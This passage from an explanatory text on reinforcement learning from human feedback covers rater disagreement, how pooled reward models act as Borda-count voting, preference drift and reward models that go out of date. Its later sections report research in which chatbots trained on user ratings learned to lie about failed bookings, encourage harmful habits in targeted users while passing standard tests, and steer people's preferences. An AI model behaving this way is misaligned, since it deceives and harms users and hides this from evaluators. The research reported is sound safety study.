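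A more practical experiment taught one group of ten volunteers to calculate regret themselves and another group of ten to calculate partial return. Both groups' choices moved significantly towards the model they had learned. The rewards learned from the regret group's choices were better, but those learned from the partial return group's were comparatively poor, so a closer fit to the formula did not guarantee a better result. When people were trained in one game and tested in another, the partial return training carried over but the regret training did not, perhaps because the harder regret calculation had tired people out. Rewording the question helped only in some settings.

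These experiments changed the quantity that people judged by, but did not address biases such as a taste for confident prose. Stiennon and colleagues came closer to doing so by giving their raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, after the 2019 project had produced summaries that raters liked and researchers didn't. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Such training can correct a bias that the researchers recognise, but raters will also learn any bias that the researchers share.

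## Many raters treated as one

Training raters can bring them closer to one standard, but some disagreement remains, and the usual loss for a reward model does not depend on which rater made each choice. Each record in the reward model's training data contains a prompt, a winning response and a losing one. If Ana prefers A to B and Ben prefers B to A, the loss is the same as if one person had answered twice and changed her mind.

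### How often raters agree

Developers seldom see the disagreement, because they usually pay for only one judgment per comparison. Ouyang and colleagues did this to save money, and Stiennon and colleagues did it to collect as many comparisons as possible. Agreement rates therefore come from small subsets that several raters judged. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, sent 5% of their questions to five raters each.

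The table below also includes figures from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who collected conversations with an assistant at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The last column corrects for chance agreement, so 0% means people agree no more often than if they answered at random, and 100% means they always agree.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | By chance | Corrected for chance |
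|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 60% | 25% | 47% |
| | Researchers with raters, on sentiment | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| | Researchers with raters, on summaries | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| | Researchers with raters | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| | Raters with one another | 72% | 50% | 44% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters with one another | 73% | 50% | 45% |
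| | Raters who supplied no training data, with one another | 77% | 50% | 55% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with raters | 63% | 50% | 26% |

After the correction, the researchers in 2020 agreed with one another no more than those in 2019 had. But the raters' agreement with the researchers rose from 28% to 54% on summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues kept only raters who passed a threshold for agreement and speed, and dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on. Bai and colleagues let raters follow their own intuitions about what is helpful and did not filter them by agreement, which may explain why their agreement figure was lower. Selection doesn't always raise agreement, though. The InstructGPT raters who supplied no training data had taken no screening test, yet they agreed with one another more often than the screened raters did.

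Much of the disagreement is over close calls. Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, about 80% on the easiest, and about 95% when they had discussed the pair. Discussion can correct an oversight, but people may also give way to a colleague. A developer could raise agreement by using only easy pairs, but *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that these offer only superficial learning opportunities.

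Agreement was also low in a more recent project, *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), for which 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses from AI assistants. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a typical worker's agreement with the average of the other workers was 0.32. OpenAI's o3 model matched the human average better, at 0.58.

These rates don't show whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different things. Suppose two randomly chosen raters agree 72% of the time about a pair of summaries. They might all prefer summary A and each pick it with a probability of 83%, or 83% of them might always pick A while 17% always pick B. Both cases produce the same agreement rate, since 0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72. Pooling the labels averages out errors in the first case but overrules a minority in the second.

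### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues openly described whose preferences their model was aligned to. The raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and used a shared chat room to ask them about difficult cases. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, who had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the company's own networks. Raters could not see why a customer had sent a prompt, and what a customer wants may differ from the interests of the people who use the customer's product.

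Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of its own raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data. The small drop is good evidence that a pooled reward model can predict the choices of similar raters hired through the same channels, but it is little evidence about people those channels don't reach.

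A large dataset can come mostly from a few people. Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers light instructions and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for this, but at one stage of the project, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data.

### The voting rule inside the loss

When raters want different things, a single score has to favour some of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that training with the Bradley–Terry loss then ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rate of winning against the others.

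Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The first group chooses A over both alternatives, and everyone chooses B over C. Adding up each response's win rates gives

A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

B: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4

C: 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.4

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters put A first.

The proof is short. At the scores that minimise the loss, the wins that the model predicts for each response add up to the wins in the data. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, derive a version of this condition with an extra term for a penalty on large scores. Without that term, it reads

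Σ_y σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ_y (rate at which x beats y)

where σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, and each response also counts as beating itself half the time. Every response faces the same list of opponents, so the left side depends only on the response's own score and rises with it. More wins in the data must therefore mean a higher score.

In the example, the best fit places B 0.31 points above A and A 1.24 points above C. It predicts that raters will choose A over B 42% of the time, but they actually do so 60% of the time. No set of scores can match all three rates, and the best fit is less accurate on A against B because this makes it more accurate on the pairs that involve C. If training then starts from equal probabilities with a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy produces B about 95% of the time.

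Voting theorists call A the *Condorcet winner* because it beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to select the Condorcet winner among the known failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. Nash learning, which trains a policy to win head-to-head comparisons, would choose A every time. But B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last, so the example doesn't establish that the Borda count is a bad rule. It does show that a developer who chooses a loss function also chooses a voting rule, and can easily do so without noticing.

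The Borda count has two further properties that a developer might not want. First, the winner depends on which other responses are in the data. If raters compared only A and B, A would win with 60%, so adding C, which nobody ranks first, changes the winner from A to B. Second, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2.

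Procaccia and colleagues studied what happens when a dataset contains near-copies of a response, which is likely when language models write the responses. They had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, the reward model gave romance the highest average score. After they added near-copies, art came first, although the raters had not changed. They propose weighting each response by the share of all possible responses that lie closest to it, so a near-copy splits its weight with the original. With this weighting, adding near-copies hardly changed the scores. The method requires the developer to define the space of possible responses, and the experiment doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

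The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses compared equally often, and a model that can assign any score to any response. Real comparison data are far sparser, so the theorem describes the direction the loss pushes the scores, which a trained network may not follow exactly.

### How much people care

A vote records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The question is whether it should mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose that 80% of its users have high incomes and find the information a small nuisance, worth −1, while it is worth 10 to the other 20%. Mentioning the grant is better on average:

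0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

Now let each student choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. Low-income students choose the answer with the grant almost every time, and the others choose it 27% of the time. Altogether it wins

0.2 × 1.00 + 0.8 × 0.27 ≈ 0.42

of its comparisons and receives the lower score. Raising its value to low-income students from 10 to 1,000 would make no difference, because they already choose it almost every time.

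Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested this on artificial data. Some options had the same value for everyone, between 0 and 0.8. The rest were worth up to 2 to half the population and nothing to the other half. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average values. The option with the highest average value, 1, has only the same Borda count as an option worth 0.45 to everybody. Discounting strong preferences can be useful, since a system that gave them full weight might serve whichever group has the most extreme views.

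Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, except for some unusual distributions, pooled scores still rank responses by average value when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The helicopter pilot's errors may have come close to meeting these conditions, but the students' preferences do not, because opinions are far more divided about the grant than about most other advice.

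Better algorithms can't fully solve the problem, because comparisons leave out some of the information needed to calculate an average. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time. Everyone may value A more by 0.41 points. Alternatively, half may value A more by 1,000 points and always choose it, while the other half value B more by 1.39 points and choose A only 20% of the time. The comparisons look identical, but A's average advantage is 0.41 points in the first population and about 499 in the second. Procaccia and colleagues proved that with just two types of rater and two responses, any algorithm's estimate of average reward can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

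Bai and colleagues asked raters how strongly they preferred a response, but dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average value a method can lose in the worst case. It defines a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, so a perfect method scores 1. In the paper's model, each person values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses by a Bradley–Terry formula based on their own values, with a sharpness s that multiplies the difference in value. At s = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

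If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

when there are many possible responses. At s = 5 this is about 2.5. The proof uses a population like the following. About 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The few who love the special response choose it nearly always, and the many who slightly dislike it choose it a little less than half the time, so every pair splits 50–50. The special response has an average value of about 0.025, against 0.010 for the others, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from them.

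Nash learning reaches this limit exactly, with or without a restriction on how far the policy may move from the starting model. RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the limit (about 6.4 at s = 5) without that restriction, but can grow exponentially with s when the restriction applies.

For example, suppose s = 10 and there are three responses, X, Y and Z. One person in 5,000 values Y at 1 and the others at 0, while everyone else values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. X and Y both lose to Z nearly always, but the few people who prefer Y give it slightly more wins than X. If almost all comparisons involve Z, Y therefore scores higher than X. Now suppose the starting model almost never writes Z and training can't change it much. That leaves X and Y, and training favours Y, even though its average value is 0.0002, compared with 0.1 for X.

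This requires Z to appear in the comparisons about 21,000 times as often as X or Y, even though the starting model hardly ever produces it. Developers usually compare outputs from the model they are training or from similar ones. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can become when the compared responses come from the starting model.

### Why pairs hide the groups

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues sorted drivers into groups and fitted a reward model to each. Their method worked because each trajectory contained many actions by one person. Grouping raters in the same way would be harder because each comparison contains only one choice, and Gölz and colleagues see no hope of clustering raters who are unlabelled and may have supplied only one comparison each.

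Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. B is the obvious compromise, but every pair splits 50–50. If half instead rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, the obvious compromise is C, but the pairwise data are the same. They would also be the same if everyone answered at random.

Full rankings would distinguish these populations. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three responses, so pairwise preferences are not enough. The InstructGPT raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, but Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into as many as 36 pairs and averaged the ordinary loss over them. They kept the pairs from one prompt together during training because shuffling them made the reward model overfit, but the loss still scored each pair separately.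 The rankings therefore contained some of the information needed to look for groups of raters, but the loss did not use it.

Recording who made each comparison would also help, because several choices by one person can reveal a pattern even if each choice involves only two responses. Such a record is easy to keep, but it is much less useful if each rater judges only a few prompts on unrelated subjects.

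### Scores with a spread, and other repairs

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect disagreement without knowing who the raters were. Their *distributional preference learning* replaces each response's single score with a range of possible scores. In one version, the network gives every response an average μ and a spread s, and the predicted choice is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

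where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic one. A larger spread pulls the prediction towards 50%. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores.

The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic's public comparison data. Raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the data given to the reward models did not include which criterion was used. The researchers then used the reward models to score pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. For the "cautious" score, the researchers ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their range of scores instead of the average.

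| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, with cautious scores | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, with cautious scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

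Reward models that learned a range of scores were more likely than the standard model to prefer harmful responses, unless they also used cautious scores. The best combination roughly halved the standard model's rate of preferring harmful responses but reduced helpfulness by two percentage points. The method also detected the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The text itself explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone.

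The test mixed two sets of instructions, which probably divide more cleanly than people with different values do. It also measured only the reward models' choices and did not train a chatbot on them. A range of scores cannot recover everything that pooling loses. If every pair splits 50–50, equal averages fit the data perfectly whatever the spreads are, so the method could not find the compromise in the example with two opposed groups.

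Other repairs change whom the model serves. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), cited by Gölz and colleagues, argue that RLHF may follow a majority and ignore a minority. They propose *max-min* training, which selects the policy under which the worst-off group does best. In the example with 60% and 40% of raters, this rule would favour B, the only response that neither group ranks last. But the developer first has to find the groups and put their scores on a common scale. Because the rule does not account for group size, a very small group could also determine the result for everyone.

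Personalised reward models avoid the need for a single compromise between raters' preferences. Procaccia and colleagues cite one such approach, variational preference learning (Poddar and colleagues, 2024), and Raheja and Pochhi mention a form of DPO that models a mixture of rater types. Ouyang and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that developers could train models to represent the preferences of particular groups. They noted that somebody must decide which groups to represent, and that a model that suits its own users may still affect other people. Personalisation also doesn't correct a bias that every rater shares.

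### When one standard makes sense

The strongest defence of pooling is that raters are sometimes there to apply someone else's standard. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they judged good themselves, and hired raters because they could not do all the comparisons. Their instructions listed qualities such as faithfulness to the post, clarity and accuracy in rough order of importance, but left the exact trade-offs to practice and feedback. A rater who departs from such a standard has made an error, and averaging over raters reduces such errors. Taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers' judgments from 72% to 77%.

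They still usually collected one judgment per comparison. Three judgments on one pair cost about as much as one judgment on each of three pairs, and the three pairs also give the reward model more summaries to train on. Their attempts to clean the data mostly made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not help. For that task, pooling was a sensible use of a limited budget.

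A general assistant also needs some default behaviour, since it often knows nothing about the person asking. Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once. They presented their work as showing that RLHF can align a model to a specific group for a specific application, and did not claim that their raters, researchers or customers were the right group.

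A default doesn't have to be a simple majority view, however. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. This would require recording which raters belong to the group and deciding how much extra weight to give them. A model with a default can also still reflect how divided people are. The KL penalty could in principle preserve some variety in the answers, but developers often set it so low that an answer preferred by a modest majority becomes nearly certain, as in the earlier example of the agreeable answer. Stiennon and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05, and Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. For summaries, this mostly means that the model gives the better version every time. But InstructGPT's prompts also included controversial subjects, on which the minority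 may not have been mistaken.

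## Fixed preferences and frozen reward models

A pooled dataset combines judgments made at different times as well as by different people. Developers then usually freeze the reward model, so its scores stay the same while the policy trains. Abbeel and Ng assumed that preferences stayed fixed during two minutes of driving, but a chatbot's developers assume this from the first comparison until they replace the model.

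A frozen reward model can go out of date because the policy starts to produce outputs unlike any that raters compared, because people change their minds, or because the system itself changes what they prefer. These problems need different remedies. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends new rounds of data collection for unusual outputs, and calibration tasks and regular audits for labels that change over time.

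### Endless volleys in Pong

In the 2017 system, Christiano and colleagues kept updating the reward model while the agent practised, rather than freezing it. They repeatedly showed raters new clips of the agent's play and refitted the model to all the comparisons so far. They asked most of their questions early, and roughly halved the rate each time the agent's total practice time doubled. The agent therefore had a usable reward from the start, and the reward model could still adapt when the agent reached new situations.

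To test whether the later comparisons mattered, they also trained agents with only the comparisons collected at the beginning. These agents did poorly. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events forever.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model captured only part of the true reward. An untrained player misses most balls, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and few winning shots. The comparisons were correct for those clips, but the agent soon played in ways the clips did not cover.

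In this test, a program compared clips by choosing whichever earned more reward in the game. Its preferences were fixed and the agent could not influence them, so the change in the agent's behaviour was enough to cause the failure.

### Online, offline and in batches

Ziegler and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. In the *online* version, raters judged the current policy's outputs throughout training. They fitted a reward model at the start and
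refitted it 19 times, each time on all the labels collected so far. In the *offline* version, raters judged only outputs from the original language model.

Online collection produced better summaries. According to the paper's introduction, the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate, and raters preferred the online policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time. The results table instead gives 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. Each figure in the table comes from 1,024 texts, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the seven-point gap. The 71% and 64% probably come from different evaluations or training runs. Both favour online collection, but the results were noisy. On Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

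For the style tasks, online collection made almost no difference. With 5,000 labels each, the two versions tied at writing cheerful continuations, and the online version won 52% of comparisons on vivid description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because the style tasks needed very little data. A language model that can already recognise cheerful text only has to learn that raters want it.

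Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless decided against fully online collection for future work, for three reasons:

- **Software.** Data collection, reward modelling and policy training all ran at once, so a bug in any of them stopped the whole process.
- **Debugging.** Researchers could not easily change one component at a time, and often had to switch back to offline training to find a fault.
- **Quality control.** By the time the labelling company identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after training had ended, and they partly blamed this for their failure to stop raters from rewarding copied sentences.

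They recommended collecting data in batches. The reward model stays frozen while the policy trains, and raters then judge the new policy's outputs to provide training data for the next reward model. The proposal depended on repeating this cycle, because a developer who stops after one batch has trained offline.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference model, while retraining the reward model on a new batch of human comparisons extends the range of outputs it can score reliably. If the penalty is too weak and no new comparisons are collected, the policy can exploit errors in the reward model (over-optimisation).

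### Raters whose standards move

Raters see the latest outputs in each new batch, but they may no longer judge as they did before, even within one labelling project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled sentiment in successive batches. The average length of their runs of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, which may mean that they had started to label without much thought. Agreement fell most steeply in the later batches, where long runs were also most common.

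*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two people judge whether phrasing in research papers was annoying, and tested their consistency by repeating 80 items for each without telling them. One person gave the same label both times to 61 of the 80 items, and the other to 67. One of them also labelled 5.6% of the most recent papers' items annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another batch on a different day, though the rate was steady within each batch. These small studies show that labels can drift, but neither had people compare a chatbot's answers, so they don't show how much the labels in RLHF data drift.

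*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* models a response's score as dependent on the rater's state, such as how strained the rater is, and shows that RLHF learns from an average over those states. Suppose that rested raters choose the more careful of two answers 80% of the time and strained raters choose it 60% of the time. With equal numbers of labels from each group, the careful answer wins 70% of comparisons. The reward model then learns a score gap of 0.85 between the two answers, instead of the 1.39 that rested raters' choices imply. As with other biases that raters share, more labels would not correct a lasting shift of this kind.

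The paper proposes tests for this effect but does not measure it. Datasets often record when a rater made a choice, but usually not how long the rater had been working or what they had read beforehand.

Some evidence suggests that inconsistent answers lean in a particular direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct an opinion on the spot when asked for one. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing RLHF data, the majority's judgment about harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that more labels from the same people would not average the inconsistency away. It doesn't prove that their answers changed over time, because the inconsistent annotators may have held different views.

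### A rising bar and a stable ranking

The best evidence on drift over longer periods comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Voters can choose either answer, declare a tie or say both are bad. Every vote compared models whose versions had not changed, so changes in model quality could not explain a trend.

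From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and r the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter rejects both answers when

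max(q_A, q_B) < r

If r rises, more pairs fail, but the ranking within each pair stays the same. Individual voters seem to have become harder to please. Among those the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share of rejections rose by 1.90 percentage points a month on the same pairs of models. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

In standard RLHF, raters choose the better of two responses without judging whether either is good enough, so a general rise in their standards leaves the Bradley–Terry scores unchanged. It does affect thumbs-up and five-point ratings, because an answer that raters approved in 2023 might not get their approval a year later. Collecting these ratings in batches makes the problem worse, since people judge each new policy later than the one before and may rate an improved model no higher.

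Chen and colleagues tested a correction for such labels. For each model, they used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much standards changed each month, then subtracted that change. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could do the same by asking raters to judge a fixed set of old responses in every batch.

The stable ranking is limited evidence. It reflects which model people prefer overall, so opposite changes on different subjects could cancel out. Sixteen months is also a short time for social values to change.

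### Giving recent comparisons more weight

If people's relative preferences do change, the usual training loss treats the old ones as noise. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a version of DPO that gives older comparisons less weight. They keep the Bradley–Terry formula but let the rewards in it depend on time. The aim is to learn the reward at the current time, T, so the loss for a comparison made at time t is multiplied by

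γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is again a number between 0 and 1, but here it discounts the past instead of the future. The newest comparisons have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, which the researchers used in several experiments, a comparison 50 steps older has a weight of about 0.08.

Suppose a dataset covers 100 steps equally and everyone's preferences reverse at step 81. Then 80% of the comparisons are out of date, and ordinary DPO would learn the old preferences. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per step, the last 20 steps carry about 65% of the total weight, so DPO would learn the new ones. However, discounting also reduces the total weight of the comparisons to a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

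Son and colleagues also proved a guarantee for a simplified class of policies. If the total change in preferences has a known limit, the policy's expected shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences are fixed. Halving the guaranteed shortfall therefore takes about 16 times as much data when preferences drift, compared with four times when they are fixed.

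They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, with simulated changes of preference. In one test, two existing reward models supplied the labels, and the second replaced the first at a chosen step. The method predicted the newer preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. In another test, answers to survey questions shifted gradually from typical American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and about 55% without it. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the language model could learn the trend itself, did not help much.

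Discounting did no harm when nothing drifted, but in the test with two reward models it brought no clear benefit unless the change reversed more than about 70% of the comparisons. Chen and colleagues found no change close to that size among Arena voters, so developers may seldom need the method for general judgments of quality. It seems better suited to subjects on which public opinion or the facts have changed sharply.

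### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Discounting old data assumes that the latest preferences are the right ones to serve, which is doubtful if the system itself produced them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the usual model of reinforcement learning to cover this case. Each step has a state of the world, s, and a state of the person, θ, which includes beliefs, moods and preferences. The system's action can change both. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a), so the same action can be good or bad depending on which version of the person judges it.

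In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes such material and values each showing at −100. Seeing it once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further showing at +100. If leaving him alone counts as 0, three showings in a row have these totals:

| Whose judgment counts | Total for three showings | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
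| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show them |
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Show them |

Every number in the table is correct for what Bob wants at some point, so measuring his preferences better would not settle which row to use. Going by his initial judgment looks safest here, but if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, a system following the same rule would try to keep him one and draw him back in if he later lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

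They compare standard RLHF to the bottom row because a rater judges a response after reading it, so a response that persuades the rater of its own merits gets a higher rating, even within a single turn. A frozen reward model that guides a chatbot through long conversations is closer to the middle row, since its scores reflect what people wanted when the developers collected the data.

The length of the episode also matters. If Bob's judgment at each moment counts, influencing him brings no net gain over two showings and becomes worthwhile only from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if the change is permanent and the person can be more satisfied on average after it than before, influence is the best policy over a long enough period. Training on single responses removes some of this incentive, but the longer episodes that researchers introduced to show raters the consequences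 of a reply could bring it back.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious. The strictest allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. In Bob's case, this rules out everything except inaction. They also point out that a different story with the same numbers could make the influence look desirable. A developer therefore cannot determine from the mathematics alone which changes are legitimate and needs a normative assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued about IRL.

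### Chatbots that learn from a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the users talked to the latest version of the model and gave some conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on these labels. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already undergone safety training.

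In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

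When only 2% of users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave it only to them, while treating the other 98% appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of it, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination.

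Most of these results concern feedback that was easy to exploit from the start, so they are not evidence that the chatbots changed what anyone wanted. In the closest case, undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, more users went ahead, and those who did had a good experience and gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. They also note that paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it. Training on users' own ratings lacks that protection, and such ratings contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

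### What to do with the old labels

Unlike the Pong agent, the chatbots in these experiments received feedback on every new version. This did not prevent the harmful behaviour, because the new feedback rewarded it. More rounds of feedback can correct a reward model's guesses about outputs that raters haven't seen, but they repeat any mistake that raters still make after seeing them. Changing when people give feedback may help more, as it did in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, where ratings came after the outcome of each purchase.

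Retraining also requires deciding what to do with earlier comparisons. If only the policy has changed, they are still correct, and Ziegler and colleagues had good reason to reuse them all. If people have changed their minds for their own reasons, the old comparisons are misleading, and it makes sense to discount them, as Son and colleagues do. But if the system has changed people's minds, the old comparisons may be the better guide, and discounting them would strengthen the system's influence. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining might not free Bob, since he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

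A dataset alone can't distinguish the last two cases, since in both, early raters prefer one answer and later raters another. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed without the system. A developer could estimate this by following similar people who don't use the chatbot. That would measure how much the chatbot had changed its users, but not whether they wanted the change, as people who use a chatbot for therapy or education often do.

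## Judging a reward model by the policy it trains

To tell whether a new reward model is better than the one it replaces, developers usually train a policy on it and have people or another model judge the policy's outputs. IRL researchers also came to measure behaviour instead of rewards, with good reason. But they could often check the behaviour against a known reward, which doesn't exist for most of what people ask of a language model.

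### Comparing values instead of rewards

Arora and Doshi explain that measuring a learned reward by its distance from the true one can make it look worse or better than it is. Suppose a highway has 100 states, and the true reward is 0.1 in each of 50 middle-lane states, −0.9 in a single crash state and 0 everywhere else. One learner doubles every number. Its errors add up to 50 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 5.9, yet the best policy is the same. Another learner gets every state right except the crash, which it scores at 0. Its total error is only 0.9, but a car trained on this reward would treat a crash as no worse than driving in the right lane.

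Researchers can also measure how often the learned policy picks the expert's action. However, one wrong action can ruin the whole task while barely lowering this score. A driving policy that agrees with the expert in 99 of 100 states scores 99%, even if the remaining state is the one where a lorry has stopped in the road ahead.

Arora and Doshi conclude that the thing to compare is how much the two policies are worth. The measure is called *inverse learning error*:

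ILE = ‖V(expert's policy) − V(learned policy)‖

V lists a policy's value under the true reward from each starting state, and the bars combine the gaps between the expert's and the apprentice's values into one number. If the expert's trip is worth 8 and the apprentice's 7.5, the error from that starting state is 0.5. The error is zero when the policies are equally good, even if they differ. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 guarantee limits the same kind of gap.

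The learned reward affects the error only through the policy it produces in the test environment, and does not appear in the formula. Computing the error requires knowing the true reward, so Arora and Doshi consider the measure suitable only for formative evaluation, which means testing a method on problems whose answer is already known.

### Robots with a known reward

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks that came with reward functions. They hid these functions from the agents and later used them to score the agents. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched others trained on the true reward.

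Agents trained on 1,400 comparisons from a program that used the true reward did slightly better than agents trained on that reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit to any behaviour that usually leads to high reward, so the agent got useful guidance sooner. Similarly, a four-legged robot called Ant learned better from raters than from the program, after the researchers asked the raters to prefer clips where it stood upright. These are good results for a training method, but they also mean that the best-performing learned rewards differed from the true one. Even this test therefore measured a reward's usefulness for training, not its accuracy.

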